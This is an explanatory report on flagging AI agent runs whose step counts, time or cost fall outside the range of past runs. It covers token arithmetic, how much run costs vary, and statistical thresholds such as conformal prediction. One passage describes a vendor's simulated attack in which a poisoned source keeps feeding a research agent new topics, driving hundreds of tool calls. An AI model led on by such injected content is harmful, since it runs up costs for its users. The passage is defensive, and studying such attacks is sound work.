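# Using records of past runs to detect AI agent runs with abnormal step counts, time or cost

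## What does a monitor compare when it checks an agent run against past runs?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to search files, run commands or read web pages, until it has an answer or something stops it. Nobody knows beforehand how many calls a task will need, but anyone who uses agents regularly has records of earlier runs. Monitoring software can compare a new run's step count, duration and cost with those of past runs on similar tasks. It flags a run that falls well outside the usual range so that a person or another program can look at it.

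A monitor can compare a run's cost with the same user's earlier spending. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive a project. The agent got stuck in a loop and reviewed the same data repeatedly while he was travelling in Europe and not checking on it. He had set no limit on the number of $5 top-ups, and OpenAI charged him for more than 20 of them on some days, for a total of just under $500. No single charge was unusual, but his spending before the trip had been low, so a comparison with his earlier use would probably have shown the problem within a day.

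Larger users have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported on the chief executive of a software company whose agent spent about $1,000 in a weekend. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of managers who oversee technology spending. In it, 97% of organisations had seen an agent session go beyond its expected cost or activity, 36% had seen one do material damage to a budget or to operations, and only 32% had an automatic breaker for loops. Cognizant is a consultancy with an interest in the problem. The 36% is probably more informative than the 97%, because almost any firm could say that a session had gone beyond what it expected.

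### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex works, and *FlowPlan* (2026) describes the same cycle in several other coding agents. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and some facts about the machine. The model receives this text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers count and bill usage in tokens. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

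A *step* is one such cycle, made up of a model call and the tool call that follows it, if there is one. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops or is stopped. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, carries the context forward and enforces limits.

People use "turn" to mean different things, which matters for anyone who pools logs. Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Others use it for a single step, which *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a "round". A run of 60 steps could therefore appear as 60 turns in one log and 1 in another.

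The *baseline* is the distribution of steps, time or cost in a chosen set of past runs. A single typical figure would not be enough, because the same agent can easily use twice as many tokens on one attempt at a problem as on another. The *threshold* is the value above which (or sometimes below which) the monitor flags a run. If 95 of 100 similar past runs ended within 45 steps, a monitor might flag a new run at its 46th step.

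A *hard limit* is a fixed value at which the harness stops the run, so it needs no records of earlier runs. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, both have a setting that caps the number of iterations. Somebody has to guess a limit high enough for the longest legitimate task, which makes it far too high for the short ones.

### Steps, time and cost

Each step is a point at which the model chose what to do next. The step count doesn't change when a provider changes its prices or responds slowly, so it is the easiest measure to compare over months. But it counts all steps equally, so it doesn't measure cost. Engineers at Microsoft ran into this problem while testing TokenOps, a system Microsoft built to control the cost of individual runs. They gave a research agent deliberately garbled search results, with text cut off and prices masked, so that it kept searching. Such a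 task might loop three times or thirty, and a single step that involves a lot of reasoning can use thousands of tokens.

Bai and colleagues tracked the cost of one bug-fixing run step by step and found the same unevenness. The cost of re-reading old context rose smoothly, while other costs added sharp spikes when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a script.

Elapsed time includes delays unrelated to the agent's choices, such as slow tools, queues for the model or a test server, and waiting for people. If an agent asks at six in the evening for permission to run a command and somebody grants it at nine the next morning, the run takes 15 hours longer without any extra steps. The CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, has published advice from a team with agents in production to track this approval delay as a separate signal. Elapsed time can also be misleadingly short,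 because an agent that hands work to ten sub-agents in parallel may finish sooner than usual while spending several times as much.

People usually care about cost, which is also the measure with the most components. Microsoft defines a run's cost as the sum, over all its model calls, of input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. In practice there can be more than two prices. The provider in Bai and colleagues' case study charges separately for fresh input, output, writing context into a cache and reading it back. Each prompt in a run begins with the whole of the previous one, so the provider caches its work on that shared beginning and bills the repeated part at a steep discount.

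The discount applies only where the new prompt starts with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin's list of things that break the match in Codex includes changing the model or the available tools mid-conversation. An early version of Codex also lost the cache because a bug listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Two runs with the same steps and the same number of tokens can therefore cost quite different amounts.

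Fewer tokens don't always mean a lower cost, either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to diagnose the gaps and read the missing material again.

Keeping all three measures is useful because the pattern among them narrows down the cause. Normal steps with a high cost suggest a lost cache or a very large tool output. Normal steps and cost with a long elapsed time suggest that the run was waiting for something. Many steps in a short time look like a tight loop of calls that fail immediately.

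### Why cost grows faster than steps

The re-reading of context has a simple arithmetic. Say the first model call reads L tokens and each step adds g tokens to the context (the model's own output plus the tool's result). The second call then reads L + g tokens, the third L + 2g, and the n-th L + (n−1)g. Added up, a run of n steps reads

nL + g·n(n−1)/2 tokens.

The second term contains n², so it dominates as the run gets longer. The table below uses L = 5,000 and g = 2,000. Its last column assumes that a token read from the cache costs a tenth as much as a fresh one and that the cache never fails. It ignores output tokens and any surcharge for writing to the cache. All the figures are illustrative.

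| Steps | Tokens read by the last call | Tokens read in the whole run | Input cost with caching, in fresh-token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | 86,700 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,760,000 | 250,700 |
| 80 | 163,000 | 6,720,000 | 818,700 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the tokens by 3.7. Caching reduces the effect on cost, but the input cost still rises by a factor of 2.9. Bolin says that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. The repeated tokens still count as tokens processed, as *FlowPlan* points out, and the provider still bills for them at the reduced rate. In the runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed, these cache reads were the largest item in the bill at every stage of the work.

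An alert set at twice the usual value therefore goes off at different points in a run depending on the measure. If a typical run takes 20 steps, an alert at double the usual steps goes off at step 40, while an alert at double the usual tokens goes off at step 30 of the same run. The CNCF article recommends an alert when a session costs more than some multiple of the agent's rolling average. Anyone applying that rule to steps should adjust the multiple.

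Real runs depart from the formula in two ways. Many harnesses compact the context once it passes a certain size, replacing the history with a shorter version. This limits the cost of each call, so over a very long run the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Splitting the work among sub-agents can also lower the total. Four sub-agents that each start from a fresh 5,000 tokens and take 10 steps read 560,000 tokens in all, not counting the calls of the agent that started them. One agent that takes the same 40 steps in a row reads more than three times as many.

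### What to record for each run

None of this comparison is possible unless somebody has written down the right things. The CNCF article asks for a trace of every session that holds each model call, each tool call and each delegation to a sub-agent, with its timing and cost. For use as a baseline, each run also needs a few facts about itself:

- The type of task, since a baseline of typo fixes is no guide to a database migration.
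- The exact versions of the model and of the harness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a roughly 2.5-fold difference between harnesses in the cost of a finished feature, with the model, the feature and the review standard all held constant. An unrecorded harness update could look like an outbreak of runaway runs.
- The effort setting, where the model has one. It governs how much the model reasons before it acts, so it can raise the cost and the time without adding steps.
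- The outcome: whether the tests passed, or whether the user accepted the work.
- The reason for stopping. A run may have finished by itself, crashed, hit a hard limit or met an impatient user. If the harness cut it off at 50 steps, the log will show 50, although the task would have taken more.
- Token counts by billing type, together with the prices in force, so that last spring's runs can be repriced when the rates change.
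- Time spent waiting for people, kept apart from the rest.

A monitor can compare whole runs only if every call carries a run identifier, including calls by sub-agents in other processes. In a test system, Microsoft's engineers found that a run with a $2 budget could spend $4 while passing every check. A research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent, and each agent kept its own cost counter, starting at zero. A monitor that reads such separate counters would treat one expensive run as two ordinary ones.

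### Why bills and rate limits miss a runaway run

Most organisations already have a monthly budget and some kind of limit on requests. Microsoft objects that the monthly total comes in after the run that overspent has finished, and that nobody can tell from it which run was responsible. A single expensive run may also barely change the total. If a team's agents make 3,000 runs a month at $2 each, one run that costs $500 is 250 times the normal price but raises the monthly bill by only about 8%, which could be mistaken for the effect of a busy week. Albergotti noticed his loop from the charges because he had so little other spending.

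Limits on individual requests fail for a different reason. The gateways that enforce them check each request separately, labelled with an access key, and have no record of which requests belong together. Each request from a looping agent looks normal. SC Media quotes figures from OWASP, an open-source community for software security, in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100 without any request exceeding a limit. If the cost rose steadily, the session would total about $25.

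OWASP calls the general problem "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. The category moved from tenth place in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. The move is weak evidence about runaway runs in particular, because the category also covers attackers who use stolen keys to run up somebody's bill and competitors who query a model in bulk to copy it.

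The security company Forcepoint simulated one scenario from the list, in which a research agent consults a poisoned source and every lookup returns more "related topics" to investigate. Without safeguards, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a breaker that stops the run when tasks multiply too fast, it made one call at a cost of $0.02. This contrast comes from a vendor's demonstration and isn't a measurement, because Forcepoint simulated the lookup tool and chose both the cap of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call. With a cap of 5,000, the same setup could have shown $100. Forcepoint also told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

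A badly configured automation or a long session can cause high costs even without an attacker, according to Forcepoint's analysis, reported in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. The company's researcher thought the harder problem was deciding whose job it is to notice, because security teams rarely look at billing dashboards and finance departments rarely look at how an agent works.

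## How much do normal runs vary, and what drives the variation?

Whether a run is unusual depends on how much ordinary runs vary. Some of that variation is chance, because an agent given the same task twice will usually take different steps. The rest comes from recordable differences, such as the model, the effort setting or the task. Controlled tests can separate the two because researchers can repeat an identical task many times, which few people do in ordinary work.

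### Repeats of an identical task

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on the same 500 tasks, four times each, for a total of 16,000 runs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects, each with the project's code and tests that check the fix. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The abstract also gives differences of up to 30 times between runs of the same task, but the results don't include how often that happened.

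*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) used far fewer tasks from the same collection but many more repeats. Smékal prepared twelve descriptions of each of five tasks and ran one model, Kimi K3, 15 times on each description at each of three effort settings, for a total of 2,700 runs. Repeats with the same task, description and effort setting had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34.

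A geometric standard deviation measures spread as a factor. It is e raised to the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the runs' costs. If those logarithms follow a bell curve, the costs are log-normal, and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34 means that about two thirds of runs cost between the median divided by 1.34 and the median times 1.34. For a task with a median of 50 cents, that is 37 to 67 cents.

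The two results fit together well. Four random draws from a bell curve span about 2.06 standard deviations on average. The natural logarithm of 1.34 is 0.293, so the ratio between the most and least expensive of four runs should typically be

e^(2.06 × 0.293) ≈ 1.8.

An average ratio of 2 would imply a geometric standard deviation of about 1.37, which is hardly different. So it is normal for one repeat to cost twice as much as another.

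The ratio also depends on how many runs there are, because every additional run is another chance of an extreme. With the spread held at 1.34, it grows like this:

| Repeats of the same task | Typical ratio of most to least expensive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 |

Among 100 runs of the same nightly job, the most expensive will therefore probably cost over four times as much as the cheapest, even if nothing went wrong in any of them.

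A uniform spread doesn't explain a ratio of 30. Bai and colleagues had 4,000 sets of four runs, one set for each combination of task and model. If every set had a spread of 1.34, the largest ratio would be between 5 and 6. A uniform spread wide enough to produce a ratio of 30 would push the average ratio above 3, but the observed average was 2. Probably some tasks have a much wider spread than others, or a few runs were different in kind, such as an agent stuck in a loop. An agent that gave up after two steps would also produce a huge ratio, because its run would cost so little.

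### The case for logarithms

Smékal also compared each setting's spread in dollars with its average cost. The spread grew almost in proportion to the cost, with a slope of 1.08 on logarithmic axes, where 1 would be exact proportionality. A setting that costs ten times as much would have about 12 times the spread.

This offers a simpler explanation for another finding by Bai and colleagues, that expensive tasks vary more between runs. They concluded that agents become less stable on complex work, but expensive tasks would have a larger spread in tokens even if every task varied by the same percentage. The comparison also pools the runs of all eight models, so part of the spread comes from differences between models. Smékal's slope is still consistent with a small increase in relative instability, of around 20% for a tenfold rise in cost.

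If spread is proportional to cost, a monitor that works in dollars needs a different margin at every price level. A margin of 30 cents would be generous for a 10-cent task and far too tight for a $5 one. On a logarithmic scale, the same margin works for both, because going from 10 to 20 cents is the same distance as going from $5 to $10. Logarithms also turn effects that multiply into effects that add. If a higher effort setting multiplies the cost by about five, the monitor can subtract the logarithm of five from those runs' log costs and compare them with the others.

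Logarithms also limit the influence of a few very large runs on the average. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026), coding agents that optimize hardware designs used a median of 5.82 million tokens per run, but large runs, the largest using 45.33 million, raised the mean to 7.67 million. Nearly every set of agent runs is skewed this way. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), mean token use exceeded the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

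Neither Bai and colleagues nor Smékal tested whether costs are log-normal. Smékal uses the logarithm of cost throughout the statistics without checking the distribution's shape, and Bai and colleagues call token use heavy-tailed without fitting a curve to it. The exact shape makes little difference near the middle of the distribution, but it could matter a lot for the most expensive 1% of runs, where two curves with the same median and typical spread can differ widely.

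### Model, harness and effort

On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and on the 100 that none solved, so Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' behavior. In the more expensive models, about half of the file views and edits repeated an earlier action on the same file.

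Those models date from 2025, but newer ones differ too. *DISCERN* (2026) tests agents on scientific work. In its first stage, the models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 executed a median of 20 blocks of code per task, compared with 8 for OpenAI's Sol and 5 for its Astra. The two GLM versions made nearly the same number of model calls, but GLM-5.3 used more tokens. A monitor that tracks only steps would miss the increase in cost per run after an upgrade like that.

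The harness can matter even more. In *When Agents Fail*, token use with the same model on the same benchmark could differ more than tenfold between harnesses. Which harness used the fewest tokens also depended on the model and benchmark, so one fixed multiplier per harness can't correct for the difference.

The effort setting had the largest effect in Smékal's experiment, apart from the task itself. The geometric mean cost rose from $0.117 a run at low effort to $0.561 at maximum effort, a factor of 4.8. For individual tasks, the factor ranged from 3.6 to 6.5.

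### The wording of the task

Smékal's fullest task description had eight sections, including edge cases, assumptions and acceptance scenarios (examples of the exact behaviour the finished code must have). Cutting it to a header and a bare user story (a short statement of what the user needs and why) raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%. The cost estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%, and a 95% interval would just include zero. Cost rose by 13% to 24% on four of the five tasks and by 115% on the fifth.

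A longer description doesn't always save money, though. Removing only the edge cases, the assumptions or the success criteria made no measurable difference to the cost. At low effort, the cheapest realistic description on four of the five tasks was the raw output of the failing tests, which is roughly what a busy engineer would paste in. Smékal's explanation is that a description helps when it specifies which cases must pass. Including the finished solution in the prompt reduced the cost to between 5% and 19% of what it was with the full description.

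The wording of the description affected cost less at higher effort, probably because a model that reasons at length works out the missing details anyway. Runs with the most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as runs with the cheapest at low effort, and 1.61 times as much at maximum effort. The wording had no measurable effect on the spread between repeats, with a median geometric standard deviation between 1.29 and 1.40 for every description. A clearer instruction can therefore make runs cheaper without making their cost more predictable in percentage terms.

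### The difficulty of the task

Experts' estimates of how hard a task is only weakly predict how many tokens agents use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each fix, and Bai and colleagues compared these with the tokens that the agents used. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Roughly, if two tasks have different ratings, the one rated harder uses more tokens a little over two times in three. Of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

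The task can still have a large influence on cost. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on 100 programming-contest problems in four languages. Depending on the model, differences between problems explained 73% to 97% of the variance in the tokens that the agents wrote. These percentages probably slightly overstate the task's influence in everyday work, because contest problems range from trivial to very hard and the count leaves out the context that the agent re-reads. People's ratings apparently capture only a small part of what makes a task expensive for an agent. Earlier runs of the same task are a much better guide, and Smékal found that even one cheap trial run greatly improved a cost estimate for a new task.

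The same experiment also isolated the effect of the programming language. Agents wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml, a less common language, as in Python for the same problem. The number of extra tokens needed for Java and Rust depended on the model. Some of the extra work was repeated attempts at code that didn't compile.

### How real use compares with benchmarks

Two papers provide detailed data on coding agents in everyday use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, collected from 43 developers over eight months. A session can contain many user messages. The agent's work on one message corresponds to a run in this report, though *Agentic Coding in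 the Wild* calls it a "turn" and *TraceLab* calls it a "request".

The table compares the median with the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of runs or sessions stay below. For repeats of an identical setting with a spread of 1.34, the 90th percentile would be about 1.5 times the median.

| Source | Measure | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Model calls per run | 4.5 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
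| Liu and colleagues | Prompt tokens per run | 227,600 | 1,500,000 | 6.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Duration of a run | 63 s | 392 s | 6.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Cost per run | $0.33 | $2.44 | 7.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Duration of a run | 38 s | 6.4 min | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Cost per session | $0.61 | $13.40 | 22 |

The medians for Copilot runs are somewhat uncertain because the main text of the same paper gives different values, 3 calls and 160,200 tokens. With either set of medians, tokens vary more than calls, as expected when every call processes the context again.

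Sessions are much harder to compare than runs. The median session in the data from Zhu and colleagues has one request, and 1% of sessions have 137 or more. Waiting for the human takes up 92.3% of all session time, so a monitor for long sessions would mostly flag ones that people left open for days.

A log-normal curve is a decent approximation for costs. When matched to the median and 90th percentile of session costs in Zhu and colleagues' data, it predicts a 99th percentile of about $166, and the actual figure is $178. For single runs, it predicts about $12.50, and the actual figure is $9.33. It works badly for the length of Copilot sessions, where the same method predicts a mean of about five hours and the actual mean is about one hour.

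The curve for single runs has a geometric standard deviation of about 4.8, compared with 1.34 for Smékal's repeats. Variances from independent sources add up on a logarithmic scale, so if the 1.34 figure carried over to real use, chance would account for less than 4% of the variance in cost between real runs. Nearly all of the rest would come from differences in tasks, models, settings and people. A baseline that pools all runs is therefore very wide, and a run could cost five times the normal amount for its task without standing out.

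Some of these differences hardly appear in benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues point out that a benchmark task resembles a single isolated request, while a real request often comes after hours of accumulated context. In their data, the median model call re-reads about 119,000 tokens of earlier material, so the same ten-step request can cost much more late in a session than at the start. Copilot sessions also averaged more model calls at weekends (27 to 33) than on weekdays (22 to 28). Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious work when nobody interrupts them.

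Token use also varies between users. Liu and colleagues divide Copilot users into five types, whose token use per run ranges from 23,000 to 1.1 million. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* covers 404 engineers over five weeks at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. The JetBrains figures are weekly totals, so they partly reflect how often engineers use agents and can't show how much individual runs differ.

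Absolute numbers from benchmarks carry over poorly to real use. In three of Smékal's five tasks, the median run took 30 steps or more, which would put it among the longest tenth of Copilot runs. A step threshold based on those tasks would miss almost anything that went wrong in a typical Copilot run. Relative findings probably carry over better, such as that spread is roughly proportional to cost and that higher effort multiplies cost. The figure of 1.34 is best taken as a lower limit on the spread in real monitoring, because real comparison groups never consist of identical tasks.

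### Agents outside coding

Nobody seems to have published comparable usage data for deployed agents in other fields, such as customer service or office work. The logs of coding agents may contain a little of it. In a JetBrains survey, technical staff had used their coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of the evaluations, most often for analyzing data, brainstorming or research, so a label such as "coding agent" in a log describes the task poorly.

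Tests outside coding suggest that the type of work can matter more than most other drivers. In *When Agents Fail*, Codex with GPT-5.5 used about 14 times as many tokens per attempt on the ClawMark benchmark as on VitaBench.

Some agents also have very short runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tests models on reviewing security findings, with a limit of 12 steps per finding. GPT-5.6 took 2.35 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 took 2.49, while GLM-5.2 finished 99% of findings in a single step. A second step from GLM-5.2 would be rare and would double its usual count, but it might mean only that the model had looked something up. Step counts are too coarse to reveal much about agents like these. Tool calls vary more, with GPT-5.6 making a median of 5 per finding and as many as 23.

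## How is a threshold computed, and how many past runs does it need?

The simplest case is a job that an agent repeats under unchanged conditions, such as a nightly update of a project's software libraries. Suppose the records of its past runs contain only sound runs that finished by themselves. The threshold should be a value that few future sound runs will exceed. The share of sound runs that the monitor flags is the *false alarm rate*, and statisticians write the acceptable rate as α. With α = 0.05, about one sound run in 20 causes an alert. A lower α means a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more bad runs.

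### Mean plus a number of standard deviations

The best-known rule sets the threshold at

mean + k × standard deviation,

usually with k = 2 or k = 3. The standard deviation, often written σ, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If costs followed a normal curve (the symmetric bell curve), 2.3% of runs would cost more than the mean plus 2σ and 0.13% more than the mean plus 3σ.

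Much less is certain for other curves. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) collects inequalities for cases with few measurements and a distribution of unknown shape. According to these, up to 10% of a distribution can lie above the mean plus 3σ, or up to 4.7% if it has a single peak.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this kind of rule for agents. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises users to collect two to four weeks of records, then set a warning at 2σ and a critical alert at 3σ. For workflows with several agents, it suggests an alert at twice the historical average cost. AWS applies the σ levels to bands that its CloudWatch service fits to the data, including seasonal patterns. Using the same levels on raw costs is a simplification, but a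 useful one because anyone with a spreadsheet can do it.

Suppose that costs are log-normal with a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the spread that Smékal measured between repeats. With the median cost as the unit, the calculation for 3σ goes like this:

1. The standard deviation of the log costs is s = ln 1.34 = 0.293.
2. The mean is e^(s²/2) = 1.044.
3. The standard deviation is 1.044 × √(e^(s²) − 1) = 0.312.
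4. The threshold is 1.044 + 3 × 0.312 = 1.980.
5. On the logarithmic scale, that is ln 1.980 / 0.293 = 2.33 standard deviations above the median.
6. A normal curve has 1.0% of its area beyond 2.33.

At 3σ, the monitor would flag about 1% of sound runs, roughly seven times the 0.13% that the normal curve implies. A team with 3,000 runs a month would get about 30 false critical alerts instead of four. At 2σ, it would flag 4.0% of sound runs instead of 2.3%.

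Twice the average does better here. The threshold is 2 × 1.044 = 2.088 times the median, which is ln 2.088 / 0.293 = 2.51 standard deviations above it, and 0.6% of sound runs exceed it. But the result depends heavily on the spread. In a group that mixes different tasks and has a geometric standard deviation of 3, s is 1.099 and the mean is 1.83 times the median. Twice the mean is then 3.66 times the median, only ln 3.66 / 1.099 = 1.18 standard deviations above it, so the monitor would flag 12% of sound runs. This is about the highest share it would flag for log-normal costs, because in even wider groups the mean rises enough to offset the extra spread.

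AWS also suggests an alert when a reasoning loop uses five times as many tokens as the session average. Among similar runs with a spread of 1.34, a normal run would almost never reach five times the average cost, but the alert would also miss a stuck run that costs four times the average.

Collecting more runs doesn't fix a threshold rule that assumes the wrong distribution shape. Blatman and colleagues drew samples from a log-normal distribution whose spread works out at 1.33, almost the same as Smékal's, and used the normal curve to estimate how often values exceed a limit. The true rate was 5%, but the estimate was lower than that in 68% of the samples of 10 values and 71% of the samples of 30. A version of the method with an allowance for small samples was still too low in 17% of the samples of 10 and 25% of the samples of 30. That error rate probably rose with sample size because the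 allowance shrinks as data is added, while the mismatch in shape stays the same.

### Medians, quartiles and logarithms

A few very expensive runs in the records can inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. Two common alternatives use the middle of the data instead. The first measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances between each run's cost and the median cost. The threshold is

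median + k × 1.4826 × MAD.

The factor 1.4826 makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal curve. The other rule, Tukey's fences, uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the runs fall:

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

Both rules tolerate some bad runs in the records, but they handle skewed costs worse than the mean does. They measure spread from the middle half of the runs and set the threshold as if the upper tail were as short as a normal curve's. The table shows the share of sound runs above each threshold, assuming enough past runs to know the distribution exactly.

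| Threshold | Normal curve | Log-normal, spread 1.34 | Log-normal, spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2σ | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Mean + 3σ | 0.13% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Twice the mean | depends on σ | 0.6% | 12% |
| Median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD | 0.13% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) | 0.35% | 2.1% | 8.5% |

The remedy is to apply the same rules to the logarithms of the costs and convert the result back into dollars. Mean plus k standard deviations then becomes

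geometric mean × (geometric standard deviation)^k.

For a job with a geometric mean of $0.50 and a spread of 1.34, the threshold at k = 3 is 0.50 × 1.34³ = $1.20. If the costs are log-normal, the first column of the table applies again for any spread.

But the threshold then depends on the untested tail of the log-normal curve. For this reason, Blatman and colleagues reject such transformations for small samples. One of their datasets, 21 measurements of radioactive caesium, looked log-normal on a plot, but they couldn't fit a log-normal curve to it with enough confidence.

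The geometric mean and the spread are also only estimates from the records, and errors in them raise the average false alarm rate. Even if costs are exactly log-normal, the rate at k = 3 rises from 0.13% to about 0.9% with 10 past runs, 0.4% with 20, and just under 0.2% with 100.

Excluding the run being checked from its own baseline matters when the sample is small, because the largest of n values can't be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above their mean. With ten runs, including the one being checked, the limit is 2.85, so a 3σ alert can't go off however extreme that run is.

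### Thresholds from ranks

Another approach assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and uses only the order of the past values. The obvious version is the empirical quantile, such as the 95th percentile of past costs, but it is slightly too low in small samples. With 20 past runs, many programs place the 95th percentile just above the second-largest value. A new run from the same distribution has a 2/21 probability of exceeding that second-largest value, so the real false alarm rate is over 9% instead of 5%.

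Conformal prediction, a family of methods that makes few assumptions about the data, corrects this. The rule, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it in more general form, works as follows for a single measure:

1. Sort the n past values from smallest to largest.
2. Compute (n + 1)(1 − α) and round it up to a whole number k.
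3. Use the k-th smallest past value as the threshold, and flag a new run that exceeds it.

This method works because the new run is one more draw from the same source as the past runs, so its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 values. It exceeds the k-th smallest past value only if its rank is above k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The rounding in step 2 keeps this probability at or below α and, unless there are ties, no more than 1/(n + 1) below it.

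The rule needs at least 19 past runs for a false alarm rate (α) of 5%. With n = 19, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest past value. With 18 runs, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and the rule can't give a threshold because there is no 19th value. A false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 runs for the same reason. A nightly job reaches 19 runs in less than three weeks but needs over three months to reach 99. AWS's two to four weeks of records would give it 14 to 28 runs, which may be enough for a 5% threshold but is too few for a 1% one.

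The same comparison can produce a score instead of a yes or no. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the conformal p-value of a new run as

p = (number of past values at least as large as the new one + 1) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 past runs took 60 steps or more, a new run with 60 steps has p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The monitor flags runs with p at or below α. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past runs. With 99 past runs, a run slightly longer than all the others and a run a hundred times longer both get p = 0.01, so reviewers need to see a flagged run's actual cost as well as its p.

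Step counts often tie because they are small whole numbers. Ties make the rule flag fewer sound runs. For example, if the threshold is 12 steps and several past runs took exactly 12, fewer than 5% of sound runs will take 13 or more.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines as the joint distribution of the values staying the same under any reordering. Somebody who received the old values and the new one in shuffled order could then do no better than chance at picking out the new one. Independent runs of the same job under the same conditions meet this requirement, but runs on a steadily growing project don't, because the newest run is more likely than any earlier one to be the longest. The monitor would then flag far more than 5% of sound runs. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that data collected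 over time often violate the assumption, and that newer methods relax it.

### How far a single threshold can be off

The 5% is an average over all the sets of past runs that a team might have collected. Any actual team has only one set. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, warn that with little data the result for a single set can be far from the average. For a continuous measure such as cost, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k, which gives these ranges for α = 5%:

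| Past runs | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Range in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest value | 5% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 59 | Third-largest | 5% | 1.4% to 10.3% |
| 99 | Fifth-largest | 5% | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th-largest | 5% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

Therefore, if two teams run the same job and each has 19 past runs, one team might get a false alarm every few hundred runs, while the other might get one every seven runs.

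A *tolerance limit* deals with this by adding a confidence level. It is a value that covers at least a given share of future runs with a given confidence. The standard formula comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks and is easy to derive. The largest of n past values fails to cover 95% of future runs only if all n values fell below the true 95th percentile. Each does so with a probability of 0.95, so all of them do with a probability of 0.95^n. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%, and 0.95^59 = 0.0485 is the first power that qualifies. To cover a share γ with confidence β, the condition is

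1 − γ^n ≥ β.

Setting a threshold that covers 90% of future runs with 95% confidence requires 29 past runs, and covering 99% with the same confidence requires 299. A nightly job takes about ten months to produce 299 runs.

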